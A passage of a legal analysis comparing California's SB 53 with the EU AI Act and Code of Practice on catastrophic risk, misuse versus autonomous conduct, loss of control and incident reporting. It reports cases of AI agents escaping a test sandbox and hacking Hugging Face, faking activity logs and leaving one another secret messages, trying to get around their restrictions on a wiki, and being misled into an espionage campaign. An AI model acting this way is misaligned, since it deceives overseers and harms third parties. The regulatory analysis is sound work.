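The defense also depends on somebody noticing the pattern. Each hospital sees one shutdown and four deaths, some of which might have happened anyway. The EU's Code makes the pattern easier to find. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory that reports a serious incident must include any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as combined data on near misses. The signatory may also cover several similar incidents in one report. The Code doesn't set a yearly limit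 on deaths, but an official could use these reports to work out the yearly total.

The single-incident requirement matters less before release than after an attack. A model that can shut down one hospital can probably shut down 15 on the same night. At four deaths each, that would kill 60 people. If that is foreseeable and material, the developer has to treat it as a catastrophic risk, even though the attacks so far have been small. The requirement fully excludes only harms that can't happen all at once. Whether the developer assesses other harms depends largely on which scenarios it thinks of.

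### A 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths

Suppose a developer's experts believe that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 100. It is unclear whether such a risk is catastrophic under SB 53, because the statute doesn't give a minimum probability.

One approach would be to compare the expected death toll with the threshold of 50. The risk would qualify because its expected toll is 100. A 1 percent chance of 4,000 deaths would not qualify, because its expected toll is 40, but a 90 percent chance of 60 deaths would, because its expected toll is 54.

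The wording doesn't support this approach. The figure of 50 applies to the people who would die or be seriously injured if the incident happened, so 60 deaths and 4,000 deaths both meet the threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads the definition in much the same way, paraphrasing it as harm that the use of a model "could cause". On this reading, probability matters only through the words "foreseeable and material".

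If a court read "material" as a fixed minimum probability, such as 1 in 1,000, the results would be absurd. A 1 in 500 chance of injuring 51 people (about 0.1 expected injuries) would be material, while a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 10 million people (5,000 expected deaths) would not.

A sliding scale makes more sense, with a lower probability threshold for worse harms. American courts already do something similar in securities law, weighing a possible event's probability against its magnitude to decide whether it is material to investors. SB 53's legislative findings similarly call for care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. Under this approach, a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths would almost certainly be material.

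Even a sliding scale would miss risks that are small for each developer but large in total. Projections for 2030 put the number of frontier models above 200. If each of 200 models had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 percent a year, yet each developer might call its own risk immaterial. SB 53 makes each developer responsible for assessing its own models but doesn't require any developer to calculate the combined risk across the industry.

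Bonta's lawsuit may be the first serious test of what "foreseeable" means for AI agents. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI had described the breakout as "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Reuters.

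An attack can be the first of its kind and still be one that a careful company would have seen coming. Whether this attack was foreseeable depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Hardly any AI accident is foreseeable if OpenAI had to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate to break into that particular platform, but most are if it only had to predict that an escaped agent with hacking skills might hack somebody.

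A ruling on the statutes cited in the caption would probably influence a court that later applied SB 53's definition, but wouldn't bind it. Whatever the ruling, developers will find it much harder to call the next such attack unforeseeable. OpenAI itself called this one a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Two providers and one risk

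Signatories of the EU's Code must estimate how likely a harm is as well as how severe it would be, but the Code doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

Suppose two providers find that their models can break into the control systems of small water utilities. Each estimates a 3 percent chance per year of an attack that leaves a city of 200,000 people without water for two days. One rates the risk "moderate" and releases its model, while the other rates it "critical" and holds its model back. Article 3(65) provides no basis for deciding which provider is right.

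The Code does push companies toward a common standard. Their frameworks must be "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to manage the risks. A provider whose limits were much looser than its rivals' would struggle to meet this standard, and the AI Office can compare their frameworks. But a common standard does not necessarily make companies safe, because it will be lax if they all are.

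The EU does use numbers, but for other purposes. The computing threshold and the figure of 10,000 business users help determine which models to regulate. Under the Code, a company's security must also be able to resist outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The drafters were therefore willing to use a figure when they wanted every company to prepare for the same kind of attacker. The experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to explore new thresholds based on capabilities, but these would again classify models rather than set a level of harm.

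California has a version of the same problem, because each developer sets its own capability thresholds. Suppose two developers give their models the same virology test and both models score 70 percent. If one developer set its threshold for catastrophic risk at 60 percent and the other at 80 percent, only the first has to apply the mitigations in its framework. Both developers are asking whether their model could seriously harm more than 50 people, which is more agreement than the EU guarantees, but they can still reach different answers.

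Legislators could combine the two approaches. The AI Act presumes that a model above its computing threshold is among the most capable, and lets the provider argue otherwise. A law could treat harm the same way by presuming that any risk to more than 50 people is serious enough and requiring developers to justify leaving out smaller or slower harms. Companies would keep a clear threshold for the worst cases, but they would at least have to explain in writing why they left out harms like the hospital attacks. This would mean more paperwork and more disputes about the cases below the threshold.

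### Changing the measure

California's yearly review covers who has to comply, not what counts as a catastrophic risk. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on the three definitions under review until the end of May 2026, and included a space for optional input. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed, and none appears to have come out since.

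The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature must approve any change, even to those three. Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. California's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by rulemaking, according to the California State Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators removed that power as a concession to the bill's opponents.

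Leaving the casualty figure out of the yearly review is defensible. A computing threshold goes out of date as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, but 51 deaths will be just as bad in 2030 as in 2026. Letting only legislators change the figure also prevents an agency that might want to please the industry from raising it. The argument is weaker for the $1 billion figure, because of inflation, and weaker still for the list of dangerous conduct, because models may become able to cause harm in ways that nobody foresaw in 2025.

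In the EU, the wording of Article 3(65) is hard to change, but each signatory of the Code sets its own working numbers and can easily change them.

California's November 2026 recommendations seem to leave the casualty and damage figures unchanged. Neither the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) nor the longer list in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) includes a change to them.

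The most drastic proposal would rely on judgment instead. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe was close or that people were in serious danger of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. An open standard suits this power better than a number, because officials facing an emergency can't wait to find out whether 45 people will die or 55. But an open standard also gives officials more room to make mistakes, so court review is very important.

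The recommendations aren't binding unless the legislature enacts them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. If legislators also changed the casualty or damage figures, California's definition would no longer match New York's and Illinois's, and developers would lose some of the benefit of a single definition for all three states.

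## Human misuse, autonomous conduct and loss of control

SB 53 covers only harms that come about in certain ways, so a harm can far exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion and still fall outside the statute. It covers a model that helps a human attacker with the deadliest weapons, but for cyberattacks and ordinary crimes it seems to cover only a model acting more or less alone. The EU's Code makes no such distinction between a model that helps a person and one that acts alone.

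| | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Help that significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or raises the possible impact; also accidents |
| Conventional weapons | Only if the model itself commits a listed crime with no meaningful human oversight | Not a specified risk, but a possible risk to public security |
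| Cyberattacks | Only with no meaningful human oversight | Help that enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user, and mass casualties or damage result | People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Information already public | Excluded, unless the other source is a foundation model | No exclusion, though it affects how much the model lowers barriers |

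METR's (2026) comparison of the laws lists the same risks for New York and Illinois as for California, so what follows about SB 53 largely applies to the other two states' laws.

### Help with weapons

SB 53 asks how good the model's help is, while the Code asks what difference it makes. The answers usually agree, but they can come apart when a lot of ordinary help adds up. Suppose a model spends six months translating papers, keeping records and planning the work of a group that wants to make a nerve agent. No single answer is beyond a good student, yet the group would have given up without them. That help probably lowers the barrier significantly, so the Code would cover it. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that none of it was expert-level. (The state could reply that only an expert could have done all of it correctly.)

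A model might give a weapons scientist expert-level advice that she already knows. That advice wouldn't lower any barrier for her, and SB 53's requirement of a material contribution would probably exclude it.

The Code also covers more stages of an attack. In Zacherl's copy, its list runs from design and development through acquisition to distribution and use, while SB 53 mentions only creation and release. Suppose a group steals a finished weapon from a military depot, and the model helps only to plan the theft. The group has acquired a weapon but not created one. A court might read "release" broadly enough to include the theft that made it possible, but the developer could reasonably argue against that reading.

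The Code and SB 53 also differ on accidents. If a vaccine laboratory follows a model's bad safety advice and infects a town, the Code's weapons category applies, but SB 53's doesn't, because nobody made or released a weapon.

SB 53 does not cover an attack with conventional weapons, such as the stadium bombing described earlier, if people stay in control of it. But the statute can apply if a model flies armed drones on its own and kills 90 people, because a human who did that would be guilty of murder.

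The Code doesn't name conventional weapons among its four specified risks either, but its list of dangerous capabilities includes "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" after the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. "Such" could mean weapons in general or only weapons of similar destructive power. Either way, a signatory has to consider risks to public security, but it could drop help with bomb-making from its own list of risks by showing that older models give the same help. The two regimes may therefore give similar results for an ordinary bombing that people plan and carry out.

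### Information that is already public

SB 53's exclusion for information already public in "a substantially similar form" matters mainly for weapons. It applies to information a model outputs, so it wouldn't help the developer of a model that broke into a power company by itself, even if every method it used came from a textbook.

The word "form" limits the exclusion considerably. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered across 40 papers, and a specialist would need a year to find them and put them in order. If a model does this in an afternoon, the exclusion shouldn't apply, because the individual facts were public but the assembled instructions weren't. If the same instructions were already in an obscure book held by a few libraries, the exclusion probably would apply, even though hardly anyone would have found the book without the model. The statute doesn't define "publicly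 accessible", so it's unclear how obscure a source can be.

Other foundation models don't count as public sources. If they did, one careless release could excuse every later model that gave the same dangerous guidance.

The rule extends to free models that anyone can download, because a foundation model can be of any size. A developer may therefore have to assess help that people could already get from a model on their own laptops. But the developer could argue that its new model may not have contributed materially to the harm if a group could have used the free one instead. The material contribution condition might then allow the comparison with other models that the exclusion forbids.

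Posting a chatbot's dangerous answer on a website may also create a loophole, because the website is a public source and isn't a foundation model. A court could close the loophole by asking where the text originally came from, but the origin will get harder to trace as models write more of the web.

The Code has no such exclusion. It relies on the idea of uplift, since whether help lowers a barrier depends on what attackers could already do, but it doesn't specify whether that includes what they could do with other models. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can produce a workable plan with a search engine, 20 in 100 with last year's chatbots, and 22 in 100 with a new one. The new chatbot's uplift is 17 in 100 compared with the search engine but only 2 in 100 compared with the older chatbots. SB 53's exclusion favors the comparison with the search engine.

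Parts of the Code let signatories judge a model by comparing it with existing ones. A signatory comparing its model with an accepted older one may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk, and can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. A model also needs none of the Code's protections against theft if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. The theft exemption is easy to defend, because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what is free. Disregarding minor gains is more dangerous, because ten small gains add up to a large one, though the Code's conditions on the older model limit this.

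### A $2 billion cyberattack

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack the software that runs warehouses. The gang chooses the victims, the model finds the weaknesses and writes the malicious code, and the gang reviews the code before running it. In one night the attack destroys records and equipment worth $2 billion. The gang could not have done this without the model.

A cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help appears to fall outside SB 53. The statute lists cyberattacks as one kind of "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the oversight condition applies to them as it does to murder or theft. The neighboring weapons clause covers a model "providing expert-level assistance", which shows that the drafters could write a rule about helping people. The July 2025 draft included such a rule for cyberattacks, but the drafters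 removed it.

Most commentators read the clause the same way. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) applies the condition to both crimes and cyberattacks, as does Goodwin. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarizes the clause as "autonomous cyberattack", and METR's wording is almost identical. These sources mostly restate the statute without considering how it applies to an attack like the gang's, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this reading than it appears.

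A memo on SB 53 and the EU AI Act by the law firm Freshfields comes closest to a contrary view. It tells clients that the definition "explicitly covers" large-scale cyberattacks, without mentioning human oversight. But the memo summarizes the whole definition in two sentences and doesn't argue for a wider reading, so the omission is probably just for brevity. CSIS is inconsistent on this point. Its summary lists cyberattacks separately from crimes with minimal human control, but its main text applies "limited human control" to both.

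The legislature's findings offer a better argument for the wider reading. In AGORA's copy, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and its first example is AI-enabled hacking, which most people would take to include a hacker using AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned, in its September analysis, that state-sponsored attackers could use models against power grids. But it is hard to use findings to read back into a law words that legislators removed. The findings also still have a purpose under the narrow reading, because someone who launches a model against a power grid and leaves it to work alone is also using it maliciously.

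The attorney general could also argue that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful oversight", because oversight normally means that someone is there to prevent harm. This would bring the gang's attack inside the definition. But the definition also uses the word "intervention", and an intervention needn't be well-intentioned.

When an attacker gets a model past its safeguards, the attacker evades the developer's control, and the model does what its user wants. The other argument treats this as evasion by the model. If every such case counted, the evasion clause would cover almost any misuse, and the limits in the other two clauses would have little effect.

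On the narrow reading, a criminal who launches an attack can create a catastrophic risk only if they leave it unsupervised. The same reading could distort safeguards. A developer might require a person to approve each important step its model takes. This is a sensible protection against the model's mistakes, but it gives no protection when the person approving the steps is a criminal. Even then, the requirement could take the risk outside the definition.

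The gap is smaller before release than it appears after an attack, because a model that can carry out a major cyberattack alone can almost certainly help people carry one out. A developer that tests for the autonomous ability will therefore learn much about the model's ability to assist. The gap matters most for a model that assists people very well but gets stuck when working alone. Its developer could truthfully report no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks, even if its staff believed that the model could help a gang do $2 billion in damage.

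Finding flaws in software is an example of such help. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself, which worried the White House enough to consider reviewing models before release. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", and a search for flaws isn't obviously one. If people used the results in their own attack, the model would have acted autonomously only in the search, which the clause may not cover.

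Legislators could have applied the "expert-level assistance" standard to cyberattacks, as they did to weapons. There are two reasons for caution about covering such assistance. Security professionals use models to find weaknesses before criminals do, and almost any good coding model could assist in an attack to some degree. A human-directed attack also leaves a person to prosecute. But the thresholds for damage and material contribution would already exclude minor help, and the point about prosecution applies equally to nerve agents.

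Critics can easily miss that SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks directed by people. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that several companies have found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks, and it describes SB 53 as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". Yet it doesn't mention the omission when it criticizes the law for lacking verification, standards, a way to update it and an emergency response.

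The gang's attack is clearly cyber offence under the Code, because the model made a large and sophisticated attack possible. It doesn't matter that people supervised it. The Code treats a model's autonomy as one possible source of risk, so a signatory might write one scenario in which a gang directs the attack and another in which the model acts alone. Help with a crude attack on a single shop would fall outside the category, because the attack would be neither large-scale nor sophisticated.

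### The 2025 espionage campaign

Assistance can be hard to separate from autonomous conduct, as a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows. A group the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers misled the model about the purpose of the work and got into a small number of the organizations.

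Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets, then stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in. The model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders have had little means of checking Anthropic's figures.

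The campaign wouldn't have met SB 53's definition. The law wasn't yet in force, and the reported harm was stolen information, with no mass casualties and no known loss near $1 billion. It's also uncertain whether Claude legally counted as a frontier model. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above the computing threshold, none of them Anthropic's, though developers rarely publish their computing figures.

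If the attackers had instead used a frontier model, divided the work in the same way and destroyed $2 billion worth of data, the case would depend on whether a few human decisions counted as "meaningful" oversight.

Whether the person understood what the model was about to do and could have stopped it is a better test of meaningful oversight than their share of the work. A factory manager may do 1 percent of the work and still supervise all of it. Someone who reads the evidence that a model can enter 12 companies, then rejects 4 and approves 8, is exercising meaningful oversight. Approving 300 requests in an hour, each within a second, wouldn't qualify. On Anthropic's account, the campaign looks closer to the first case, because people made the decisions at the points where the attack became more serious.

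A court would probably have to ignore the choice of targets at the start, because somebody always launches the model and no attack would qualify as autonomous if that ruled it out. The later approvals are hard to dismiss. Under the statute, the conduct must have no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so a few real decisions could take the whole attack outside the definition, even if the model did nine-tenths of the work. The July 2025 draft used the looser phrase "limited human intervention" for crimes such as extortion, and four to six decisions would fit that phrase much better.

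The attackers had good reason to stay involved because the model was unreliable. As models become more reliable, attackers will have less reason to check their work, and more attacks will qualify as autonomous. SB 53 will therefore cover this kind of attack only once a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised, which may be well after it becomes useful to attackers. Some models may already be that reliable. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others said in November 2026 that models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software.

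A developer assessing a model before release can't know how closely future criminals will supervise it. But if a long attack involves only five human decisions, the developer can foresee that some attackers will run the model without them. If the model could still do $1 billion in damage, the developer should assess that risk under SB 53. The harder case is a model that fails without those decisions. The statute gives developers a reason to leave that risk out, though a cautious developer would assess it anyway.

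The number of approvals matters much less under the Code. A signatory would want to know whether the model lets a small team attack 30 organizations at once, and how much damage that could do. Close human supervision might lower the estimate by slowing an attack, or raise it by correcting the model's mistakes.

### Losing control of a model

According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first American frontier AI bill to include loss of control, followed by the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The loss-of-control clause has no condition about human oversight and doesn't require a crime, but the risk must still meet one of the two harm thresholds.

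Suppose that during testing a model copies itself to an outside server, and its developer needs two days to shut it down. Under the Code, this is evidence about loss of control. Under SB 53, the developer also has to consider what the model might do after escaping. If it can break into hospital systems, it could plausibly cause mass casualties, but if it has no known dangerous skills, the developer could conclude that there's no catastrophic risk.

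Without this link to harm, a law would cover trivial cases, such as a model that keeps editing a file after its user tells it to stop. That model has literally evaded its user's control, but reports of every such case would overwhelm officials. The weakness of requiring the link is that harm from an escaped model is unusually hard to predict, because nobody chooses the model's targets, its developer may be unable to monitor it, and it might acquire new abilities. The Code lists self-improvement and the creation of other AI models among the possible origins of the risk.

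SB 53 does require a large developer's framework to cover risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. This matters because the first escapes might well happen in developers' own laboratories. The provision has become more important since developers' own agents broke into outside organizations in 2026, but it too applies only to catastrophic risk.

The Code may also cover a loss of control in which the model doesn't evade anyone. Suppose power companies come to depend so heavily on one model that shutting it down would cause blackouts. People could still switch it off, but not safely, so they would arguably have lost the ability to shut it down reliably. A signatory could object that the causes listed in the Code, such as deception and power-seeking, mostly concern the model's own behavior. SB 53 rules out the broader reading, because "evading" describes something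 the model does.

SB 53's evasion clause covers a model that evades the control of its "developer or user", and it does not require the user to be law-abiding. Suppose a criminal gang tells its model to attack one warehouse company, and the model spreads on its own to 40 others and does $2 billion in damage. The model has evaded its user's control, so the risk of such an attack can count as catastrophic under the statute. If the gang had chosen all 41 companies and kept control of the model throughout, the same damage would probably fall outside the definition.

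## Which incidents each definition makes reportable

Much of the reporting duty in California's SB 53 depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so the limits in that definition also affect which incidents the state learns about. A developer would have to report a runaway model that destroyed $2 billion worth of business records, but probably not one that destroyed $900 million worth and hurt nobody. The EU defines reportable incidents without mentioning systemic risk.

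### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". In AGORA's copy, the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and didn't occur in a test meant to produce it

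The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is reportable if it injures even one person, however slightly. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and stops the elevators in an office tower, and a visitor breaks her wrist on the stairs. The developer has to report this, even though the harm is far from catastrophic.

Property damage alone doesn't count in either case. A thief could copy a model's weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody got hurt, and by then it might not know that its model was involved.

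The clause on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret, because the statute doesn't explain when a risk has "materialized". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, assume that the harm itself has to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. The clause could also be read to cover smaller harms of the kind the developer foresaw. For example, a developer might have identified autonomous attacks on banks as a catastrophic risk, and its model might then carry out such an attack but cause only $300 million in losses. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, because a loss of $300 million isn't the harm that made the risk catastrophic.

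Deception is the only one of the four that can be reportable when nobody and nothing has suffered harm.

New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The incidents that must be reported could still differ slightly, because two clauses refer to each state's own definition of catastrophic risk, and law firms report that Illinois added fraud to its list of crimes.

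The duty to report may also start earlier in New York, where, IRMI explains, a developer need only learn facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In California the duty starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company still investigating whether its model had deceived it might therefore have to report to New York before California. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's takes effect until January 2027, so neither covered the events of 2026.

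### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
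- serious harm to property or the environment

A serious incident can involve a single victim, and the system doesn't have to do anything resembling a crime. If a hospital follows a model's wrong dosing advice and a patient dies, that counts as a serious incident. Under SB 53, even 300 deaths from such advice wouldn't be reportable, because nobody stole the model, lost control of it or used it as a weapon.

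DLA Piper notes that companies have widely criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. For example, a two-day blackout may be a serious disruption but not an irreversible one, since the power comes back. The clause on fundamental rights could be much broader than it looks, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. An agent that copied customers' records might therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody lost money. That is only a possible reading, and it is unclear whose legal obligation the agent would have infringed.

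act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55 as requiring providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while the duty falls on providers of models. This mismatch probably matters little for agents, because an agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, which makes it a system.

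The Code is more explicit about hacking. Under Commitment 9, signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, even if nobody is injured. These include cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights, and a model copying its own weights out. It is debatable whether this commitment is an interpretation of Article 3(49) or goes beyond it, because a voluntary code can't add to a legal duty. A provider could argue that a breach that harms no person, property or right isn't a serious incident under the Act, though that argument would be awkward for a signatory that has agreed to report such breaches.

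Signatories also accept, in a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they must start gathering relevant information before an incident occurs, because records may be scattered or overwritten by the time it does. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but doesn't specify such record-keeping.

The table applies the two regimes to some simple cases. The results are readings of the texts, not rulings.

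| Case | SB 53 | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights; nobody gets hurt | Not reportable | Covered by the Code as a cybersecurity breach |
| An escaped model destroys $900 million in records; nobody gets hurt | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Reportable as serious harm to property |
| One patient dies after a hospital follows a model's advice | Not reportable | Reportable |
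| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work; no harm follows | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable |

California's definition is broader than the EU's when a model deceives its own developer. Such deception may be the best early warning of a later disaster, but the EU's definition mostly depends on harm that has already happened.

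### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's production database. It was unclear at the time whether they had taken customer or partner data. OpenAI (2026) said at the end of July that it was also checking for effects on other third parties.

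There were no reported injuries, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. In California, that leaves only the deception clause.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks like a deceptive technique against the developer.

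Some experts object to describing the agents in such human terms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, argued that words like "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the models were directed to do. Her point matters more for "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define, than for deception. A false log entry can be one of the deceptive "techniques" the statute refers to, whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive.

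The exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, so if a model escaped during a test and injured somebody, the developer would still have to report it. Press coverage suggests a broader exception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting duties as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

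The exception also requires an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert the developer's controls. For example, a test might tell a model that its developer is about to replace it, then check whether the model tries to disable the monitoring. Without the exception, developers would have to file a report each time such a test produced deception, which might discourage them from running it.

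Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exception, because OpenAI was testing for hacking and nothing suggests that the test was meant to produce an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is designed to make models break through security controls, and that OpenAI's own controls were the nearest ones to the models. That reply seems weak, because OpenAI built the test environment to contain the agents, not as a target for them.

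Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." They reason that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it might do, and that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The opposing argument is fairly good. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight among its kinds of conduct, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a real company. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI itself called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The company would find it hard to claim as well that the attack showed no material increase in risk.

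But the statute doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If OpenAI's own assessments had already rated its models as capable of such an attack, it could argue that the attack only confirmed what it knew. On that reading, a company that rated its models as more dangerous would have less to report.

California's officials concluded that the attack wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It's unclear from Snow's quoted remark which condition he thought was missing. The hearing took place before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, and the office doesn't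 appear to have revisited the question since. Snow's reading of the statute wouldn't bind a court.

In the EU, the attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much more easily. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was also reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

### Does the AI Act apply to a model under test?

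Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model that escapes from its developer's laboratory before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face".

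The lawyers' argument may not help OpenAI much here. Only one of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, would presumably have been covered already, unless OpenAI could show that a version with its filters switched off was legally a different model.

If the official is right that the Act applies only once a model escapes, the Act doesn't require the provider to build a secure test environment. The Code partly avoids this problem because its signatories agree to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. An unreleased model from a company that hasn't signed could remain outside the rules until it escaped.

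### Anthropic's breaches and other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. No injuries were reported. Whether the incidents were reportable under SB 53 would again depend on whether the models deceived Anthropic. If a gap in the test's setup left real companies within reach, and a model attacked them as though they were part of the exercise, it did so without deceiving Anthropic. It's also uncertain whether the models were large enough to count as frontier models in California. Under the Code, each break-in could be a serious cybersecurity breach, however it happened.

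A German case shows that an incident can involve little damage. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes an investigation by four security experts into DseWiki, a site that developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to store results and leave tips for later agents. The experts counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some agents also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

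Defacing a wiki is hardly serious harm to property, so the case for reporting this incident under Article 3(49) looks weaker than for the Hugging Face incident. In California, the attempts to get around restrictions might count as subverting controls, but the state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agent left notes on a public website, which makes deception harder to show.

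Punto Informatico also mentions attacks on Australian sites. If an agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but only read patients' records, nobody would suffer a bodily injury, so whether SB 53 required a report would again depend on deception. The loss of privacy would be serious, but it would probably not breach obligations under EU law, and an agent under test might have had no effect on the EU market. If the agent had instead escaped its developer's control and deleted a note about an allergy, causing a patient to have a severe reaction, the developer would have to report the incident to California, because SB 53's definition isn't limited to injuries in the state.

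### What the companies reported

The public record of filings is incomplete, and it doesn't closely follow the size of the incidents.

| Event | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI informed it before going public | Official said the attack was below the reporting threshold |
| Break-ins at three companies | Anthropic informed it before going public | No known report |
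| Agents on the German wiki | OpenAI filed an incident report | No known report |
| RubyGems incident | OpenAI filed no formal report | No known report |

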